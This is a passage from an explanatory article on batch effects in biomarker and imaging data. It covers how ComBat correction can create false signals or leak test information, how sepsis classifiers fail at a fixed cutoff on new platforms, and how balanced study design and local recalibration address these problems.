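Within each hospital this is 1/(1/5 + 1/1) = 0.83, so the two hospitals together provide 1.67. An analysis that treats the corrected data as free of batch effects compares six cases with six controls, which gives 3, so it underestimates the variance by a factor of 1.8. In a large sample with the same proportions, a test meant to flag 0.1% of unrelated genes would flag about 1.4%, or 280 of 20,000 instead of 20. ComBat's shrinkage can reduce the effect, but adding patients doesn't remove it. Nygaard and colleagues confirmed this with random numbers in place of real measurements, using 12, 120 and 1,200 samples.

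They also reanalysed an experiment that had compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version in cell cultures. Several of the 17 microarray chips held samples from only one of the two drugs. When the researchers corrected the data using ComBat with the treatment included, 2,011 genes differed significantly between the drugs. When they instead accounted for the chip in the statistical test, only 11 did. The 2,011 genes are not the original study's published result, because that study had prepared its data differently.

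*Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* (Price and Robinson, 2018) describes a false signal created by batch correction. Price and Robinson compared chemical marks on the DNA of 30 placentas from three genetic groups, spread thinly over seven chips. Before correction, no sites differed significantly between groups. After correction with ComBat, 9,612 sites differed in one comparison and 19,214 in the other. The false signal disappeared when they added 29 placentas from the same laboratory run and grouped the six chip rows into three, which gave them more samples for each estimate.

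These studies counted differences between groups and did not test predictions. A classifier trained on such data could still look accurate in cross-validation, because the correction also used the diagnoses of the held-out patients. The same correction can't be applied to a new patient, because it requires the diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict.

*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* describes handling batch effects and the main analysis in a single model instead of correcting the data first. This works well for finding genes, but a prediction model with a term for each training batch has no value for a new batch.

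### Correcting training and test patients together

Even a correction that ignores the diagnosis can leak information if it uses the test patients' measurements. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024) measured this leak in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, using simulated brain scans with known site effects. They corrected the scans with ComBat, then trained a classifier to recognise the site. With ten sites of 25 people each, guessing would give 10% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was 9.6% on people held out of both the correction and the training, but only 5.4% when the researchers corrected everyone together before splitting the data, which made the correction look better than it was. With 250 people per site, the two figures were 10.0% and 8.5%.

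Accuracy can fall below chance because correcting the training and test data together makes their averages depend on each other. If the average of all 25 people at a site is set to zero and the 20 training people average +0.1, the other five must average −0.4. A classifier that has learned to associate slightly high values with this site will then tend to be wrong about the site's test patients, whose values are low on average.

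The remedy is to learn the correction from the training patients and apply it unchanged to the test patients. Marzi and colleagues built a software component that does this. This approach works only if the test patients come from the training sites. *Distributed Harmonization* points out that, for an unseen site, standard ComBat has to re-estimate all its parameters with every site taking part.

Correcting the data is harder still with only one patient from a new hospital. If a measurement is 2 units above average, the machine may read 2 units too high or the patient may be ill, and there is no way to tell which from one value. More patients make the local average more precise. With 25, its standard error is a fifth of the standard deviation between patients. But the average still combines the machine's offset with the local patients' health, so a correction based on it can remove signs of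 disease from the data at a hospital with sicker patients.

### Sepsis decisions on a new platform

One way to avoid the problem is to use only information from within each sample. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *High AUROC can mask decision failure in sepsis transcriptomic classifiers*, compared this approach with three others on blood samples from four public cohorts. They trained a logistic regression on 9,508 genes to distinguish 93 septic patients and healthy people, using part of the dataset on which Kolev and colleagues had trained their sepsis test. Two of the other cohorts also used microarrays, and the third used sequencing.

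The first approach scales each gene by its average and spread in the training cohort, and the second by its median and interquartile range in that cohort. The third replaces each gene's value with its percentile rank among all genes in the same sample before scaling. The fourth scales each gene by its median and interquartile range in the new cohort, without using any diagnoses.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of septic and healthy people classified correctly, at a cutoff of 50%. A model that gives everyone the same label scores 0.50.

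| Preprocessing | Microarray, 73 people | Sequencing, 79 people | Microarray, 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training average and spread | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Training median and range | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Ranks within each sample | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| New cohort's median and range | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With the first approach, the model classified everyone in all three new cohorts as healthy, yet its AUC was 1.00 in both microarray cohorts and 0.999 in the sequencing cohort. A linear model can fail this way when a new laboratory's values for some genes are consistently higher or lower. Each shift changes everyone's score by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but can move them all to one side of the cutoff.

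The collapse also happened in the two microarray cohorts, so the change to sequencing cannot be the only cause. Zheng and Chen could not separate the effects of platform, laboratory and patient mix.

Ranks were the most stable option that needed no other samples from the new cohort. They stay the same if a machine doubles every value in a sample, but they can change if it raises only some genes, so ranking would not remove every platform difference. Scaling by the new cohort worked about as well but needed enough people. When the researchers estimated the medians and ranges for the sequencing cohort from only five people, the balanced accuracy averaged 0.90 over 100 random draws and fell as low as 0.68. The choice of people also matters. If the reference group included only septic patients, their typical values would become the new zero and the model would miss the disease.

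Zheng and Chen also trained models for the harder task of distinguishing sepsis from inflammation without infection and tested them on 21 people. Both versions that used the training cohort's scale again gave everyone the same label. Balanced accuracy was 0.70 with ranks and 0.80 with scaling by the new cohort, but the sample is too small to tell which is better.

### Imaging models at unseen sites

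Imaging researchers call this kind of correction *harmonisation*, and they often judge it by whether a classifier can still identify the site. The result depends on whether the classifier is retrained on the corrected scans. In *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026), classifiers trained on the original brain scans identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.92, but only 0.33 to 0.45 on scans corrected by three different methods. New classifiers trained on the corrected scans reached 0.87 to 0.91, so most of the site information was still there. Even a real loss of site information does not show that the correction worked, because excessive correction can also remove biological information (*Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, 2025).

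A better test is whether predictions improve at a site the model has never seen. Xin, Gardner and colleagues (2026) adapted ComBat for this purpose in *ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites*. They keep the averages, covariate effects and spreads from the original sites and estimate only the new site's shift and scale, so the original data can stay at their hospitals. For all but two of 63 brain imaging sites with 3 to 20 people each, the typical difference in cortical thickness from a full ComBat correction was below 0.1 mm.

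The team then used scans of 12,396 healthy adults from 45 studies as a reference, like a growth chart. They converted the cortical thickness of 300 people from 30 other sites into percentiles for their age and sex, and trained a classifier on these to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing. In cross-validation that held out whole sites, the AUC was 0.77 without correcting the new sites' data and 0.85 with correction.

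Part of that gain may be an artifact of the test. The correction was fitted to at least three healthy volunteers at each site, and the same volunteers appear to have been the controls in the classification test. Fitting the correction to them pulls their values towards normal. At a site with three volunteers and no shrinkage, the volunteers' variance around their own average is two-thirds of its true size, while the patients' variance around that average is four-thirds. Patients would look twice as variable even if the disease had no effect. Using some volunteers to fit the correction and others to test it would show how much of the gain is real.

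Two other studies are less encouraging. *Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction* (2026) used six brain connectivity datasets. Harmonisation clearly improved two of its methods when the correction used the test participants' true ages. When the researchers held out a whole dataset and left it uncorrected, one of the two methods kept a visible but smaller advantage.

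*Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization* (2026) compared five harmonisation strategies for models that predict whether treatment will eliminate a breast tumour. Across the strategies, AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.65 in one new cohort, 0.66 to 0.70 in another and 0.54 to 0.61 in a third. The study found no significant difference between its own method and the others, either in these cohorts or in its internal tests. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, and the sepsis study suggests that preprocessing can matter far more for decisions at a fixed cutoff.

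### Preventing the problem by design

The most reliable solution, and the main advice of Nygaard and colleagues, is to spread cases and controls evenly across batches before measuring anything. When every batch has the same share of cases, subtracting the batch average removes none of the average difference between the groups, and errors in the estimated batch shifts affect cases and controls equally.

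Price and Robinson describe another team's study of DNA methylation in lean and obese men. The team first ran all the lean men's samples on four chips and all the obese men's on four others. It found 25,650 differences in methylation, and 94,191 after correcting the data with ComBat. When it generated the data again with both groups spread equally over the chips, it found none, with or without correction. Simple randomisation may not be enough for a small study. Price and Robinson had randomised 84 samples, but the 30 they needed for their comparison ended up unevenly distributed.

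Recruiting both cases and controls at every site applies the same principle earlier, before transport and storage can affect the samples. Even a small number from the missing group helps. By the formula of Nygaard and colleagues, a site with 100 cases and no controls provides no information about the disease that is free of site effects. A site with 90 cases and 10 controls provides 9 units of this information, and a site with 50 of each provides 25. Ten controls therefore provide over a third of the information that an even split would, and rebalancing during training can then use them.

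Laboratories can also measure the same reference sample on every platform or in every batch. In *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data*, Walker, Liao and colleagues apply this approach to blood from patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. If a gene's measured expression in a shared blood sample is 8.0 on one platform and 8.6 on another, the 0.6 difference cannot come from the patients. The laboratory can subtract it from later results, even for a single patient or when all the cases were measured on one platform. The laboratory needs to measure the reference sample several times to average out measurement noise.

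A reference sample reveals only differences that arise after it is added. In the platelet study, blood had waited longer at some hospitals than at others, and a reference added later in the laboratory would not have shown this difference.

### Recalibrating and refitting with local patients

Local recalibration changes the predicted risks and leaves the measurements alone. It needs patients whose outcomes are known, whereas scaling by a new cohort needs only their measurements. The usual form fits two numbers, a and b, to the local patients:

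log-odds of new risk = a + b × log-odds of old risk

The constant a raises or lowers every risk, and b makes the predictions more or less extreme. If only the disease rate has changed, adjusting a is enough. The biomarker model from the two-hospital example predicts risks of 70% and 30%. In a clinic where 10% of patients are diseased, the correct risks are 21% and 4.5%. Subtracting 2.20 from the log-odds of both predictions gives these values.

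The number of patients needed depends mainly on how many of them have the disease. With 100 patients from this clinic, about ten of them diseased, sampling error would typically put the estimate for a positive biomarker between 12% and 34%. With 1,000 patients, the range is 17% to 24%.

Recalibration could also have fixed the sepsis models with an AUC of 1.00, since some cutoff separates septic from healthy people perfectly. Zheng and Chen tried recalibrating them without success, but they used only patients from the training cohort, whose data do not contain the new laboratory's shift.

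When b is positive, recalibration never changes the order of two patients, so it cannot remove a shortcut. Take the model with the biomarker and the machine signature at the third hospital, where patients use either machine regardless of disease. The best recalibration has a = 0 and b = 0.26:

| Machine | Biomarker | Original risk | Recalibrated risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 90% | 64% | 70% |
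| A | negative | 63% | 54% | 30% |
| B | positive | 37% | 46% | 70% |
| B | negative | 10% | 36% | 30% |

The Brier score improves from 0.286 to 0.239, slightly better than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone. But the model still ranks healthy-looking patients on machine A above patients with a positive biomarker on machine B, and the AUC stays at 0.60.

When Kolev and colleagues applied their sepsis test to intensive care patients, the calibration slope, which corresponds to b, was 0.24, so the predictions were far too extreme. Recalibration could correct the slope but not improve the AUC of 0.730. Even at the best cutoff, chosen on the same patients, the test detected 87% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 64% of patients without an infection.

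Changing the order requires refitting the individual input weights. At the third hospital, refitting would shrink the signature's weight towards zero and restore the AUC of 0.70. With only two inputs, 100 local patients would be enough to put the two middle groups in the right order more than 99% of the time. A blood test with thousands of genes has far more weights to estimate, so developers usually keep the refitted model close to the original or refit only a few parts.

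In the intensive care databases, a model trained only on local data needed between about 100 and 15,000 patients to match the outside model. A refitted model can also learn the new hospital's shortcuts, such as which patients get portable X-rays, and may then fail when the hospital changes its equipment or routines.
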